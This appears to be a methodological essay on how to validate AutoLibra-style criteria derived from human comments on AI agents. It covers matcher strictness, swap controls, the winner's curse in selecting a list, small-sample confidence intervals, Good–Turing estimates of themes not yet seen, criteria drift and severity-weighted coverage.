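At every cutoff in the table, the criteria that the answer failed also resemble the physicians' criteria less than the ones it satisfied. If comments on agents follow the same pattern, matching will work better for praise than for complaints, and developers most need to know about the complaints. Reporting coverage separately for positive and negative aspects requires no extra work, since the matcher already keeps them apart.

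Whether two criteria match can depend on how strict the definition is. One HealthBench question comes from a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit. A physician criterion asks the answer to tell her to work with the staff to arrange immediate transport, by ambulance or other means, and to follow their guidance. A generated criterion asks for immediate transfer to a facility with surgical capabilities if complications arise. An answer that says only "get to a hospital with a surgery unit" satisfies the generated criterion but fails the physician's, so the generated criterion doesn't logically imply the physician's and the match doesn't justify a perfect score, even though most people would say the two cover the same point.

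Logical implication is too strict a test for criteria derived from comments. A −1 for "Element Interaction Accuracy" does not imply that the agent ignored the iPhone menu, because any other wrong click could have produced the same score. A rule general enough to apply to many runs can almost never imply a remark about one of them. Requiring only a shared topic, however, is too lenient. If the judge gave that −1 because the agent mistakenly closed a cookie banner, and the judge never noticed the wrong phone, the complaint about the phone should not count as covered.

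The sensible standard is that the comment and the verdict should concern the same behaviour at the same point in the trajectory. AutoLibra already has half of what this requires, since grounding ties each aspect to a part of the trajectory. If the judge also had to name the steps behind each verdict, the matcher could compare the two locations, and people could check the matcher's decisions much faster.

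Calibrating a matcher against human judgment can also make it stricter. In early tests, Liang and colleagues found GPT-4 too lenient as a matcher, so they had it rate each proposed match from 5 to 10. They kept only matches rated 7 or higher, because those rated 5 ("somewhat related") or 6 ("moderately related") did not reliably agree with human judgment. This cutoff is still a choice, but it is based on what people accept as a match.

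### Matching comments to the wrong runs

A simple control is to match each comment with the traits of a different trajectory. The comment cannot be about that trajectory, so any remaining coverage must come from something other than the judge's reading of the run the comment describes.

Liang and colleagues used this control to test whether GPT-4 was writing generic criticism that would fit any paper. They compared the human reviews of each paper with GPT-4's review of another. For journals in the *Nature* family, the other paper came from the same journal and the same broad category, such as the biological sciences. The share of GPT-4's criticisms that matched those of an individual reviewer dropped from 30.85% to 0.43%. For the machine-learning conference ICLR, they swapped papers within the same year, and the share dropped from 39.23% to 3.91%. It is unsurprising that more matches remained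 at ICLR, because its papers come from a single field, where reviewers often ask different authors for the same kinds of experiment.

So GPT-4's criticisms were specific, but the result does not show that the matcher rarely makes mistakes. In the labelled sample, each comparison of two reviews involved roughly four criticisms per review, or about 16 pairs. At 1.75% per pair, a criticism would be falsely matched about 7% of the time, far more than 0.43%. Most false matches probably occur between criticisms of the same paper, which often use the same terms to make different points. Swapping papers removes these difficult cases, so it can't replace the labelled sample for measuring f.

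In AutoLibra the control would test something different, because the judge scores every run against the same list. In CoGym, the judge gave −1 for "Responsiveness and Efficiency" in 75% of runs, so a complaint about a slow agent would match a negative trait in about three out of four other runs. The figure for "Communication Clarity & Notification" is only 8%, so a complaint about unclear messages would rarely match the wrong run. High coverage of complaints about slowness shows that the list includes a common problem, but it is weak evidence that the judge can tell a slow run from a fast one.

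Suppose coverage is 85% with the right runs and 60% with the wrong ones. The 60% is still informative, because it reflects criteria that address what people bring up and faults that the agent repeats in many runs. But only the other 25 points depend on the judge having looked at the right run. If the gap were close to zero, a team could replace the judge with a table of each criterion's usual verdict and get about the same coverage.

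Swapping runs of the same task is a harder test than swapping runs of different tasks, because a comment about phones obviously does not fit a run about recipes. The judge's reasons can also reveal the swap. In the illustration by Zhu and colleagues, each trait comes with a short reason, one of which mentions quinoa. A matcher given those reasons will reject many swapped traits because of the subject alone, so the control is worth running both with and without them.

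Swaps can also fail to break the connection they are meant to break. Dhole creates deliberately bad answers to health questions by telling a model to follow criteria from unrelated questions. When Skalnes and colleagues repeated this with GPT-5, the answers still satisfied 58% of the physicians' criteria, compared with 67% for ordinary answers. The model still had the original question and evidently kept answering it.

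### A criterion that fits everything

The other control is to add a criterion that is too vague to be useful and see whether the matcher accepts it. For example, a list could contain only "The agent does at least one thing well" and "The agent makes no mistakes". On almost any run, a judge will score the first +1 and the second −1. A lenient matcher can then link all praise to the first criterion and all complaints to the second.

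On the recipe run, this list would have a coverage of 100% and a redundancy of zero, compared with 50% and 75% for the real criteria. Even when a comment contains only complaints, its redundancy is just 50%. The useless list scores better on both measures, and nothing in the formulas prevents this. The only protection is a matcher that does not link "did not choose the iPhone 14" with "makes mistakes".

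A milder version of this problem appears in AutoLibra's own results. Sotopia's designers used separate dimensions for financial benefits, knowledge and keeping secrets. AutoLibra produced a single criterion, "Goal Achievement & Outcome Effectiveness". Zhu and colleagues attribute this to minimising redundancy and argue that the broader criterion often captures the same behaviour. That may be true, but a developer who sees a −1 for goal achievement still has to find out whether the agent overpaid or gave away a secret. The redundancy score works against the instruction to group only very similar behaviours, which favours narrower criteria.

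Vague criteria can also produce many ties. On HealthBench, Dhole observed that judges using broad criteria such as accuracy and completeness often marked both the good and the bad answer as satisfactory. Criteria written for the specific question separated the two more often. A verdict that hardly changes between answers will also hardly change when trajectories are swapped, so a list that gets its coverage from vague criteria should show only a small gap between the right runs and the wrong ones.

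To run the control, a team can score the two vague criteria alone on the held-out comments. AutoLibra instructed its annotators to avoid general verdicts, so hardly any of their aspects should match either criterion. The coverage the matcher reports is therefore close to a worst-case value of f. If it is 10%, vague wording can't add much to the coverage of the real list. If it is 80%, the prompt needs a stricter definition of a match before anyone uses coverage to choose between lists.

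## Choosing a set of criteria and scoring it on unseen comments

The grouping model takes the number of criteria as an input, and it can return a different list each time it runs on the same comments, even with that number fixed. Zhu and colleagues therefore generate many lists and choose one by its coverage and redundancy.

### The search for a list

The search starts with 20 lists of 4 to 13 criteria each. The judge applies each list to the trajectories that the criteria came from, and the matcher's results are used to calculate the list's coverage and redundancy. Zhu and colleagues drop every list whose coverage is more than one percentage point below the highest, then pick the least redundant of the rest. They generate new lists whose lengths are within two criteria of the winner's and repeat the process until coverage and redundancy stabilize, usually within three rounds.

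Coverage has priority because a list that misses most complaints is of little use, even if it produces few superfluous verdicts. But coverage alone would favour long lists, since an extra criterion can add a match and rarely removes one. With the one-point tolerance, a shorter list can be selected when longer ones add almost no coverage.

Here is one round with invented numbers. Suppose 80 trajectories yield 120 aspects, and these five lists have the highest coverage of the 20.

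| N | Aspects covered (of 120) | Coverage | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97 | 80.8% | 57% |
| 7 | 101 | 84.2% | 60% |
| 8 | 102 | 85.0% | 64% |
| 9 | 103 | 85.8% | 69% |
| 12 | 103 | 85.8% | 75% |

The highest coverage is 85.8%, so a list must cover at least 84.8% of the aspects, or 102 of them, to qualify. The lists with 8, 9 and 12 criteria qualify, and the one with 8 wins because it has the least redundancy. The next round tries lists of 6 to 10 criteria. If a list with 8 criteria wins again with about the same scores, the search ends.

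The list with 7 criteria lost by a single aspect, although its redundancy was four points lower. One false match could have changed the winner, so the exact value of N means little. Close scores may also explain why the more elaborate searches that Zhu and colleagues tried, including genetic algorithms, did no better than this simple one. If the best lists differ by only one or two aspects, a more elaborate search can improve the score only slightly.

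### How much the chosen lists cover

Zhu and colleagues ran the search on four data sets. The highest coverage for each N levels off at around 6 to 10 criteria, depending on the data set. Redundancy keeps rising because a longer list produces more verdicts on each run for the same comments. The best coverage is 88% on both WebArena and WebVoyager, but only 60% on Sotopia.

Zhu and colleagues think coverage is low on Sotopia probably because its tasks are too diverse. The judge was also least accurate there, with 85% of the reviewed instances fully correct. But if each instance contains one aspect, and every mistake in the other 15% caused a missed match, fixing them all would raise coverage only to about 75%. Diversity is the better explanation, but longer lists of criteria ought to help with diverse tasks, and coverage had stopped rising by 10 criteria. Perhaps many remarks about social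 behaviour occur only once in 80 comments, so the model has nothing to group them with. Zhu and colleagues concede that AutoLibra missed rare behaviours that two of Sotopia's own dimensions, relationship and social rules, capture.

All these figures are for the comments that the criteria came from. On the held-out trajectories, coverage was less than 5% lower. Zhu and colleagues plot the held-out results without printing the values, but their illustration of the method gives a coverage of 82% on unseen WebVoyager comments. That is six points below 88%, but it can still be consistent with a drop of less than 5%, because the chosen list's coverage may be up to a point below that of the best list and rounding can account for the rest.

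They also removed the examples of good and bad behaviour from the criteria, leaving the judge with only the definitions. Coverage fell by up to 30%, with the largest drop on CoGym. The examples may show the judge what a vague definition means, but the worry is that they simply help it recognise the runs they came from. Coverage on held-out runs fell by less than 5%, which favours the first explanation. No example comes from a held-out run, so if recognition were the main benefit, coverage there should have fallen nearly as far as it did when the examples were removed.

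### Why the winner's score is too high

Zhu and colleagues expected held-out coverage to be a little lower, because the criteria contain examples from the other runs. Selection also contributes to the gap. Suppose each of the 20 lists would cover 80% of aspects in the long run. On any particular 120 aspects, some lists will cover a few more by luck, and the search picks from among those. On new comments, the chosen list's expected coverage is still 80%.

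Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its size when a system tries several changes and keeps the one with the best measured result. Leaving aside errors that all candidates share, the winner's expected overstatement is

(1 − h²) · σ · κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 candidates κ is 1.87. If the lists' coverage varies with a standard deviation of 3 points and half of the variance is real, the winner's coverage is too high by 0.5 × 3 × 1.87, or 2.8 points. Three rounds of 20 lists raise κ to 2.32 and the overstatement to 3.5 points.

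These inputs are invented, but they show that luck alone could produce most of a gap of under five points. AutoLibra's rule probably inflates coverage slightly less than the formula implies, since it doesn't always choose the list with the highest coverage. But it also understates redundancy, because it picks the finalist with the lowest redundancy.

Choosing the list on a separate set of comments would remove the advantage of testing criteria on the runs that supplied their examples, but it would still tend to favor lists that scored well by luck. So the score that a team reports has to come from comments that it didn't use to derive or choose the list.

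This is easy to overlook because nobody is training a model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes the same argument about prompts. Researchers don't change the model's parameters when they compare prompts, but the best prompt's score is still too optimistic if they measure it on the data they used to choose that prompt.

Zhu and colleagues correctly plot held-out scores only for the best list. The held-out comments stay useful as long as no decision depends on them. If a team sees a disappointing score, rewrites two definitions and tests again on the same comments, it is using those comments to select criteria. Reading the unmatched held-out comments to find out what the list lacks also makes them unsuitable for later tests, so a team should do this with the derivation comments, or stop testing on the held-out ones afterwards.

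Measurement error can make even a single harmful revision look like an improvement. Suppose a new definition lowers coverage by 3 points, and the measurement error of the change has a standard deviation of 3 points. The revision will appear to raise coverage 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* reports that in this situation the average error of an accepted change is 1.53 standard deviations, or 4.6 points here. A team that accepts the revision will therefore measure an average gain of 1.6 points, even though coverage fell by 3.

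With only 100 comments, a third set would leave fewer for derivation and final testing, so a team can use cross-validation to choose N instead. It divides the 80 derivation trajectories into five groups of 16, derives lists from four groups, scores them on the fifth, and rotates until every group has served as the test. It then derives a final list from all 80, using the N that did best on average. The team doesn't use the 20 held-out trajectories until it scores this final list.

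### What 30 aspects can show

The 20 held-out trajectories of a typical data set give about 30 aspects. If 26 of them have a match, coverage is 87%. A 95% confidence interval shows how far this could be from the figure for an unlimited supply of similar comments. The usual textbook interval works badly for small samples and shares close to 100%, so the Wilson interval is a better choice:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

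where p is the measured share, n is the number of aspects and z is 1.96. With p = 26/30 and n = 30, the interval runs from 70% to 95%. At the bottom of this range the list misses three remarks in ten, and at the top it misses one in twenty.

The small drop on held-out comments is just as uncertain. If coverage is 88% on 120 derivation aspects and 84% on 30 held-out ones, the 4-point gap has a margin of about 14 points either way. The same result on four data sets is better evidence, because pooling their roughly 150 held-out aspects (CoGym is about twice as large as the others) reduces the margin to about 7 points. A large drop is therefore unlikely on average, but any one data set could still have one.

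The calculation so far treats the 30 aspects as independent, which they aren't, because a judge that misinterprets a run can get every aspect of that run wrong. Suppose that of the 20 runs, 14 have one aspect, four have two, one has three and one has five. Coverage is 87% whichever runs the four uncovered aspects come from, but its standard error varies. It is about 7 points if they come from four different runs with one aspect each, close to the 6 points that independence would give, and about 11 points if they all come from the run with five aspects.

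Resampling whole runs takes this into account. The researcher draws 20 runs at random from the 20, allowing repeats, keeps all the aspects of each run drawn, and calculates coverage. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. When one run contains all the uncovered aspects, 36% of the repetitions leave it out and have 100% coverage, while 26% include it more than once and have about 76% coverage or less. Resampling single aspects would hide this dependence on one run. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations of language models, resamples whole groups in this way.

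For planning, a simpler correction is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced:

1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the average number of aspects per run and ρ is the correlation between aspects of the same run. If m is 1.5 and ρ is 0.4, the design effect is 1.2, so 30 aspects are worth about 25 independent ones.

Neither method makes up for having too few runs. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for standard errors that account for grouping. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. Intervals from 20 held-out trajectories are therefore probably too narrow. Where people commented on several runs, as some CoGym users did, a researcher should resample people instead of runs, which leaves even fewer groups.

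### The cost of detecting a five-point drop

Suppose a team wants to know whether coverage has fallen from 85% to 80% since it last changed its agent. It collects new comments on each version and wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. The number of aspects it needs for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

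where p₁ and p₂ are the two coverages. The answer is about 900 aspects, or 600 runs at 1.5 aspects each. A design effect of 1.2 raises this to 720 runs. At up to five minutes per run, that is as much as 60 hours of commenting for each version. With 30 aspects, by contrast, the drop has to be about 20 points before the team has an 80% chance of noticing it, even if it knows the original 85% exactly.

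Comparing two lists on the same comments takes far fewer runs, because a comment that is hard to match is usually hard for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses such a paired comparison for its sample-size formula. Suppose the new list alone covers 10% of aspects and the old list alone covers 5%. The difference is again five points, but about 470 aspects, scored with both lists, are now enough. This takes about 310 runs in total, before any design effect, compared with 1,200 for two separate samples.

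Few teams will collect that many comments to settle a five-point difference, and most don't need to. With 100 held-out runs, coverage of 85% has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is precise enough to tell a good list from a mediocre one. Teams with only 20 runs should report the interval and not use the result to choose between lists that are a few points apart.

### Adding criteria as the agent changes

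A list of criteria also goes out of date when the agent improves. In Baba-Is-AI, the early agent wandered at random, so people had little reason to comment on how well it assembled a winning rule. They had more reason to once the agent could pursue a goal.

When a new version comes out, Zhu and colleagues collect comments on it and give the grouping model the existing criteria along with the new aspects. The model must not change the old definitions, but it may add examples to an existing criterion and may add a new criterion if none of the old ones fits. The search then selects among the extended lists by coverage and redundancy, as before. Zhu and colleagues compare this to software development, where programmers keep old unit tests to make sure a new feature doesn't break an old one.

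In the 2025 version of the experiment, Zhu and colleagues started with four criteria for Baba-Is-AI, then added three, one and one more in later rounds. A list for web agents grew from seven criteria to twelve. The later additions tend to be narrower. One of them, "Wish Cart Accuracy", seems to concern a single shopping site, despite the instruction not to limit criteria to one website.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
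|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baba-Is-AI: criteria | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Baba-Is-AI: coverage | 65% | 83% | 85% | 92% |
| MiniHack: criteria | 6 | 8 | 9 | – |
| MiniHack: coverage | 83% | 82% | 88% | – |

The rise from 65% to 92% is too large to be luck, even with only 18 commented runs per round. The six-point rise in the last MiniHack round could be luck, because its margin of error would be about 10 points even if every run had five aspects. Zhu and colleagues don't say that any of these figures come from held-out comments. A held-out fifth of 18 runs would be only three or four runs, so the figures probably describe the comments that the criteria came from.

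A team can't tell from old comments whether the extended list is any good. Suppose a list covers 85% of the comments on the first agent. After the team improves the agent, 60% of the new comments concern familiar behaviour, and the list still covers 85% of those. The other 40% concern new behaviour, and the list covers 20% of those, so its overall coverage of the new comments is 59%. Adding new criteria raises coverage of the comments on new behaviour to 75% and overall coverage to 81%. If the team had scored the list only on the old comments, coverage would have stayed at 85% throughout, and the team would have missed both the drop and the recovery.

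When 18 new comments arrive, the team can first score the existing list on all of them, since none of them influenced it, and then use them to extend the list. The team can then test the extended list on the next batch. This requires no extra annotation, but the team may need several batches to distinguish a fall in coverage from sampling error.

The agent's scores are not fully comparable between rounds even if the definitions stay fixed, because the examples change. Removing the examples reduced coverage on CoGym by up to 30%, so adding more can presumably change the judge's verdicts. A team that wants to know whether its agent has improved on an old criterion should have the judge rate the old runs again with the extended list. Instead of extending the list, a team could derive a new one from scratch each time. Zhu and colleagues found that this loses no coverage in practice, but they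 extended the old list for consistency. Starting again would also remove criteria that nobody comments on any more. In MiniHack, where the list only grew, redundancy rose from 61% to 71%.

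## What the commenters leave unsaid

An unmatched trait can be a correct verdict on something that nobody happened to mention, so a rise in redundancy, like MiniHack's from 61% to 71%, doesn't necessarily mean that quality declined. Suppose a shopping agent checks out without showing the user the total, and the judge correctly gives it a −1 for this. If each person who watches the run has a 20% chance of mentioning the problem, one comment will confirm the verdict 20% of the time, but at least one of five independent comments will confirm it 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of the time.

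### Correct verdicts that count as redundant

If every trait is correct and each comment has a 20% chance of mentioning any given trait, redundancy is 80% with one comment per run, 33% with five and 11% with ten, even though the list and the judge stay the same. Redundancy figures therefore cannot be compared between data sets with different numbers of comments per run. With one short comment per run, even a perfect list will have redundancy well above zero.

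Most of AutoLibra's unmatched traits are probably correct. In the last round of Baba-Is-AI, 59% of traits were unmatched (the redundancy rate), while human reviewers marked 90% of the judge's sampled results for that game as fully correct. Even if all the mistakes were among the unmatched traits, 49 of every 59, or 83%, would be correct.

Commenters leave things out because they have only a few minutes, but also because they take some behaviour for granted. For example, hardly anyone praises an agent for not spending money without permission. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020) similarly say in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* that an interviewee who doesn't express a theme hasn't necessarily rejected it.

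Minimising redundancy therefore favours criteria that people talk about. Suppose the judge correctly scores all 80 derivation runs on two criteria, speed and asking before spending. Thirty people mention speed, and one mentions spending. The spending criterion adds one covered aspect and 79 unmatched traits. If there are 120 aspects in total, covering that one raises coverage by 0.8 percentage points. This is within the one-point tolerance of AutoLibra's search, so the search will choose an otherwise identical list without the spending criterion.

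There is still a good case for minimising redundancy. Without some effort to do so, a team would keep every criterion that matched a remark, and nobody will read forty scores for each run. A short list is easier to apply and check. Minimising redundancy also doesn't stop a list from growing when people bring up new things. When the Baba-Is-AI list grew from four criteria to nine, its redundancy ended only one point higher.

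Before dropping a criterion, a team can show someone ten of its unmatched verdicts and ask whether they are right and whether they matter. This takes a few minutes and separates criteria the judge applies badly from criteria people don't mention.

### Comparison with the experts' categories

Coverage counts only what people said, so a list of criteria can cover every comment and still miss a problem that nobody raised. Zhu and colleagues looked for such gaps by comparing their criteria with categories that the creators of three data sets had written.

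| Data set | Expert categories with a match | New criteria from comments | Expert categories without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoGym | All five | None | None |
| Sotopia | Goal completion, believability | Negotiation tactics, adaptability in dialogue, responding and ending a conversation | Relationship, social rules, knowledge, secrets, financial benefits |
| WebVoyager | Navigation stuck, hallucination, prompt misalignment | Search strategy, quality of the final summary | Visual grounding |

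The derived criteria are often more specific. WebVoyager attributed 44% of failures to the agent getting stuck in navigation. AutoLibra has four criteria for this, which are more useful to a developer than "stuck": recovering from errors, avoiding redundant steps, navigating accurately and handling access barriers. The new criteria also concern real problems, since the judge marked runs down for their final summary 18% of the time and for their search strategy 7% of the time.

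For CoGym, Zhu and colleagues also report that the judge's failure rates roughly match those researchers had labelled by hand. This match depends heavily on how they pair the categories. The researchers found communication failures in 65% of runs, but the judge gave a −1 for clear communication in only 8%. The rates look similar because Zhu and colleagues also put responsiveness, which has a 75% failure rate, under communication, although being slow is a different problem from explaining things badly. On WebVoyager the rates aren't comparable, because the experts' percentages add up to 100%, with one cause for each failure, whereas the judge can mark one run down on several criteria. The comparison is better evidence about what the lists contain than about how often failures occur.

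The largest gap is visual grounding, which accounts for 25% of WebVoyager's failures. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to observing only behaviour, but a simpler explanation is that the annotators had no screenshots. The agents apparently had none either, since they and the annotators had the same view, and an agent that reads a page as text can't misread an image. There may therefore have been no such failures to comment on. In that case, the list was complete for these agents but would be incomplete for one that works from screenshots.

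On Sotopia, broader criteria partly make up for the missing dimensions of knowledge, secrets and financial benefits, but not for relationship and social rules. Zhu and colleagues attribute this gap to the rarity of the behaviours involved, and a calculation supports their explanation. If 1% of comments mention a behaviour, 80 comments have a 55% chance of containing at least one mention but only a 19% chance of containing at least two, the minimum needed to form a group. Guest and colleagues cite a sample-size tool by Fugard and Potts, which shows that 29 participants are needed for an 80% chance of hearing a theme at least twice when 10% of people hold it. For a theme held by 1%, about 300 are needed.

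### Estimating what has not come up yet

Most teams have no expert categories to compare with, but they can estimate from the comments alone how much is missing. They sort the aspects into themes, count the themes that occur exactly once, and divide that count by the total number of aspects. If 150 aspects include 9 such themes, about 6% of future aspects (9/150) will be on themes nobody has raised yet.

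This is the Good–Turing estimate. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during wartime codebreaking, as *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* recounts. Good published it in *The population frequencies of species* (1953) with Turing's permission and gave him much of the credit. If one of the 150 aspects is removed at random, the probability that its theme is missing from the other 149 is 9/150, because only the nine singles have themes that occur once. The next new aspect is in nearly the same position as the one removed, so its theme has about the same chance of being new.

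The estimate has a standard error of approximately

√(f₁(1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂) / n,

where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of themes that occur once and twice, and n is the number of aspects. If three themes occur twice, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%.

A team should count themes that the model labels without a fixed number of groups, rather than AutoLibra's criteria. The grouping model has to sort the aspects into N criteria, so an unusual remark may end up in a large group and no longer count as a single. A person should then check the singles, because two wordings of the same complaint can look like two rare themes and make the estimate too high.

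*A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* notes that the method assumes a random sample, in this case of what these commenters would say about this agent under these instructions. If the form discourages remarks about trust, the estimate will not include them. The review calls 1 − f₁/n "coverage", which here is the share of future aspects that would fall under themes already seen, whether or not any criterion or verdict matches them.

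A small share of future aspects can still include a large number of themes. Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, analyzed Shakespeare's vocabulary in this way. His known works contain about 885,000 words, including 31,534 different ones, 14,376 of which appear only once, so the chance that the next word would be new is only about 1.6%. Efron and Thisted still estimate that he knew at least 35,000 more words, and they show that the data can't provide an upper limit. Dividing the number of known words by 0.984, a shortcut that the review also describes, would suggest only about 500 more. That shortcut works when all words are equally common, but some words are much more common than others, and so are some complaints.

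For a team deciding whether to collect more comments, the number of new themes in the next batch is more useful than the total. Good and Toulmin (1956), in *The number of new species covered when a sample is increased*, studied this problem. If the new batch is λ times the size of the old one, the expected number of new themes is

λf₁ − λ²f₂ + λ³f₃ − λ⁴f₄ + …

Suppose that 9 themes occur once, 3 twice, 2 three times and 1 four times, and the others are common. Another 75 aspects make λ = 0.5, and the formula gives 4.5 − 0.75 + 0.25 − 0.06, or about 4 new themes. Collecting those 75 aspects at 1.5 per run takes 50 runs and about four hours of commenting. The formula becomes unreliable when the new batch is larger than the old one.

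Interview researchers use a simpler rule and stop at saturation, when further interviews produce little that is new. Guest and colleagues propose counting the themes in the first four interviews and stopping when two further interviews add no more than 5% of that number. In their example, the first four interviews contain 37 themes. Interviews five and six add seven more (19%), six and seven add four (11%), and seven and eight add one (3%), so the researcher stops after eight. When Guest and colleagues tried several versions of the 5% rule on resampled interviews from three earlier studies, the interviews up to the typical stopping point contained only 62% to 83% of the themes in the full set, so finding few new themes in two interviews is weak evidence that few remain.

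Comments would require larger samples than interviews do. In a study of 60 interviews that Guest and colleagues review, the first six contained 70% of the 114 themes, or about 80. At 1.5 aspects per comment, 50 comments would mention at most 75. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (2024) adds that less structured questions may require larger samples, and AutoLibra's annotators answer no specific questions.

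Usability testing, in which researchers watch people use a product and record the problems they have, is closer to commenting on agents. MeasuringU's *How Many People Do You Need to See Trip on Your Carpet* uses the formula from the shopping example, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, to tabulate the chance of seeing a problem. Five participants have an 83% chance of revealing a problem that affects 30% of users, but only a 23% chance of revealing one that affects 5%.

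In practice nobody knows p in advance, and estimating it from the problems already found makes it too high. In one case described by MeasuringU, three participants ran into 25 problems, and the average problem affected 59% of them. At that rate three people should find 93% of all problems, which implies a total of 27, but the full study reported 40. The average left out the problems that none of the three encountered. James Lewis's correction lowers the rate by averaging two adjustments, one for the sample size and one based on Good–Turing. A team will make the same mistake if it estimates how often people mention a behaviour using only the behaviours they have already mentioned.

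### When people change their standards

These estimates depend on people judging the next run by the same standards as the last. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that standards can change within a single session. Their system, EvalGen, uses a language model to propose criteria and write several possible tests for each. A person grades some outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen keeps the tests that agree best with those grades. Nine practitioners tried it on a model that extracted the names of well-known people and things from tweets.

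Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they accepted those in which most entries were proper nouns. One participant sometimes gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. They doubt that more time would lead to final criteria, because people were adapting their standards to the outputs in front of them.

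AutoLibra avoids part of this problem by asking for comments first and deriving criteria afterwards. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) takes a similar approach with Attune, a tool that derives scoring rules from outputs because people rarely know all their criteria in advance. But a commenter's standards can still change between the first run and the hundredth. Someone might complain about three repeated clicks in an early run, then see agents repeat a click twenty times, and later praise a run for having "only a few" repeated clicks. A judge with a criterion based on the early complaint gives that run a −1, so the praise counts as uncovered. A random split hides the cause because it mixes early and late comments.

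To measure the change, a team can include ten old runs in each new batch and have the same people comment on them again. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) uses a similar control for research ideas, repeating ideas across two waves of ratings to separate a change in the ideas from a change in the raters. Having annotators look through some runs before they write anything would also help. One of EvalGen's users said everybody should have to look at 20 examples first.

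Seeing outputs can also narrow the criteria people write. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) had five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users write criteria before and after reading three model outputs for each task. The dietitians wrote no criteria about understandable wording beforehand and an average of 4.2 afterwards, so the outputs evidently reminded them of something they cared about. But after reading the same outputs, the experts, the lay users and several language models also wrote criteria that were more alike, often about features the outputs already had. Comments on an agent's runs are probably biased in the same way, towards what the agent did rather than what it could have done. Asking a few experts what they want before they see any runs would partly make up for this. Before seeing any outputs,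 the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the user follow-up questions, and the lay users wrote none.

EvalGen also reports a figure called coverage, but it means something else. It is the share of outputs graded bad that fail at least one test:

coverage = (bad outputs that fail a test) / (all bad outputs).

EvalGen counts a rejected output as covered if it fails any test, even one unrelated to the reason for the rejection. For example, if a person rejects a product description because it repeats a negative review, and the only test it fails is about length, EvalGen counts it as covered. AutoLibra would not, because the verdict has to match the complaint. EvalGen's four tests had a coverage of 73% on 100 product descriptions, which is not comparable with AutoLibra's 88% on web tasks.

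EvalGen's counterpart to redundancy is the false failure rate, the share of good outputs that fail a test, which was 39% in the same experiment. This is a clearer sign of a problem than a redundancy of 39% would be, because a person had approved each of those outputs, whereas an unmatched trait in AutoLibra usually means only that the person wrote about something else.

### Whose comments count

The lay users in the study by Szymanski and colleagues wrote no criteria about whether a diet was safe, before or after they saw the outputs. The dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 before and 2.0 after. One dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling because an output had recommended them. The groups were small, but the difference makes sense, since a person has to know that a diet is risky to complain about it. If only lay users commented on a diet assistant, the held-out comments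 would contain nothing about unsafe diets, and coverage could be close to 100% even if no criterion addressed them.

Experts also leave things out. Before seeing any output, the lay users wrote an average of 1.8 criteria about visual formatting, and the dietitians wrote none. In AutoLibra, the CoGym users' comments led to a criterion about the interface and user experience, on which the judge marked down 23% of runs. A team with access to both experts and lay users should collect comments from both and report coverage for each group.

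A pooled figure can also give too much weight to people who write a lot. Suppose professionals are 10% of an agent's users but contribute half the aspects. If coverage is 90% for professionals and 60% for everyone else, pooled coverage is 75%. Weighting the two groups by their share of users gives 63%, which is the more relevant figure if the aim is to represent the users.

How often people mention a problem is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (2018) suggests that researchers aim for the most salient themes instead of all of them, and measures salience by how many people mention a theme or how early they mention it. This works for learning what people are thinking about. But MeasuringU warns that small usability tests miss rare problems with serious consequences. One EvalGen user also distinguished criteria an output could fail from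 those it "must absolutely pass".

One solution is to give each aspect a weight for severity and calculate

weighted coverage = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of aspect i, and mᵢ is 1 if the aspect has a match and 0 if it doesn't. Here are two invented lists, scored on the same 100 aspects.

| Severity | Weight | Aspects | List A covers | List B covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a slow reply | 1 | 70 | 66 | 58 |
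| Moderate, such as a wrong price | 3 | 25 | 21 | 21 |
| Severe, such as an unauthorised purchase | 10 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | | | 88% | 84% |
| Weighted coverage | | | 71% | 88% |

AutoLibra's search would choose List A, because List B's coverage is more than one point lower. Weighted by severity, List B is clearly better. The weight of 10 is arbitrary, but List B wins whenever a severe aspect counts for more than two minor ones, because it covers four more severe aspects while List A covers eight more minor ones. Someone who hasn't seen the lists should assign the severities, because otherwise it would be easy to adjust them until the preferred list wins.

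At this rate, a held-out set of 30 aspects would contain only one or two severe ones, so the weighted figure would depend almost entirely on those. It is better to report the severe aspects separately, as "one of two severe complaints covered", and add up the counts over several batches.

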